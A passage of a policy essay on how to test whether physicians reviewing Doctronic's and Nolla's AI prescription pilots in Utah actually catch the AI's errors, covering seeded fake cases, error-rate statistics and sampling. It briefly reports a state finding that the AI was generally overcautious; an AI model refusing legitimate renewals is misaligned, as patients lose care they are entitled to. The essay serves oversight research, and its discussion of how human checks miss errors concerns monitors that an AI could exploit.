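Utah had already begun a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians were to review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

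In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the programme was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. But review makes the programme safe only if physicians catch the AI's dangerous errors, and reviewing every renewal doesn't show that they do.

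The officials had some early evidence. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Where the AI and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the AI was generally overcautious.

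Like adjudication, an analysis of disagreements misses any error that both the AI and the clinician made. The state has since arranged for an outside party to validate the company's data. This could help catch such errors if the evaluators also examine cases where the clinician agreed with the AI.

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report agreement separately for renewals that the AI approved and those it refused. This is useful because a wrong refusal usually means that a patient has to see a doctor, while a wrong approval could leave someone taking a dangerous combination of drugs.

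### What should trigger each step

Before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, there should be evidence that they would have noticed serious errors. The number of patients treated is not enough by itself to justify relaxing the check. In the acne pilot, Nolla could add about 62 fictitious patients with wrong recommendations to the physicians' queue, along with some fictitious patients with correct recommendations. A second physician could also assess the real patients without seeing the AI's choice.

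The acceptable error rate should depend on the harm. A possible serious error rate of 3 per cent might be tolerable if the worst likely result is a bad rash, but not for heart drugs. Even if physicians missed nothing, it would take about 300 patients without a serious error to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. With 250 patients, Doctronic could show only that the rate was below about 1.2 per cent.

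Before moving to weekly samples, a company should also find out what happened to its patients, for example by contacting every one of them after a few weeks. Some errors appear only when a treatment fails or causes side effects, and a physician who rereads the photographs and answers may never discover them. The company should also check whether the reviews done after prescribing led to corrections in time to prevent harm.

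A weekly sample is a weak way to find rare errors. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, an error that occurred once in a hundred prescriptions would appear in the sample about every five weeks, and one that occurred once in a thousand would appear about every 50 weeks, nearly the length of the pilot. Physicians could find more errors by also reviewing every complaint and the cases that look least like earlier ones.

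Some events should also bring back a stricter check, such as a serious error or a major update to the AI, since evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Utah can change or cancel the Doctronic pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. For the acne pilot, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's prescriptions, which gives the company a reason to keep looking for errors after the state relaxes its requirements.

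### How common testing is

Nobody knows how many organisations test their human checks, because few have to publish the results. Airport security routinely tests people's vigilance, but mostly by measuring how well they search images, not how well they check an AI. Some healthcare organisations and regulators, including Northwell and Utah, collect at least part of the evidence they need.

Researchers have studied human oversight extensively, but much less often where it takes place. Dhanorkar and colleagues reviewed the literature and concluded that most work is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Studies that measure people working with AI often lack a score for the AI alone, which is needed to test the human check. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of generative AI, only about 9 per cent of the effect sizes came with such a score,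 though this is a share of published comparisons, not of organisations.

A test may have been run even if no results have been published. Airports had recorded screeners' responses to inserted threats for years, yet Buser and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of whether the scores were reliable. Their own data ended in 2019, but their paper came out in 2025. Northwell's scans date from 2021 to 2023, and the journal article appeared in 2026.

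Organisations can have good reasons for keeping test results private. An airport that published which weapons its screeners miss would help smugglers. Others may fear lawsuits or embarrassment, and companies have an incentive to publish flattering figures and withhold the rest. Published results may therefore make human checks look better than they are.

Outsiders can still ask an organisation how many known errors its reviewers were shown, how many they caught, how many correct outputs they wrongly overrode, and when the test was done. An airport could answer these questions without revealing which weapons got through. An override rate or a description of the approval process is not evidence that the human check works, though an organisation that offers only these may have good results it prefers not to share.
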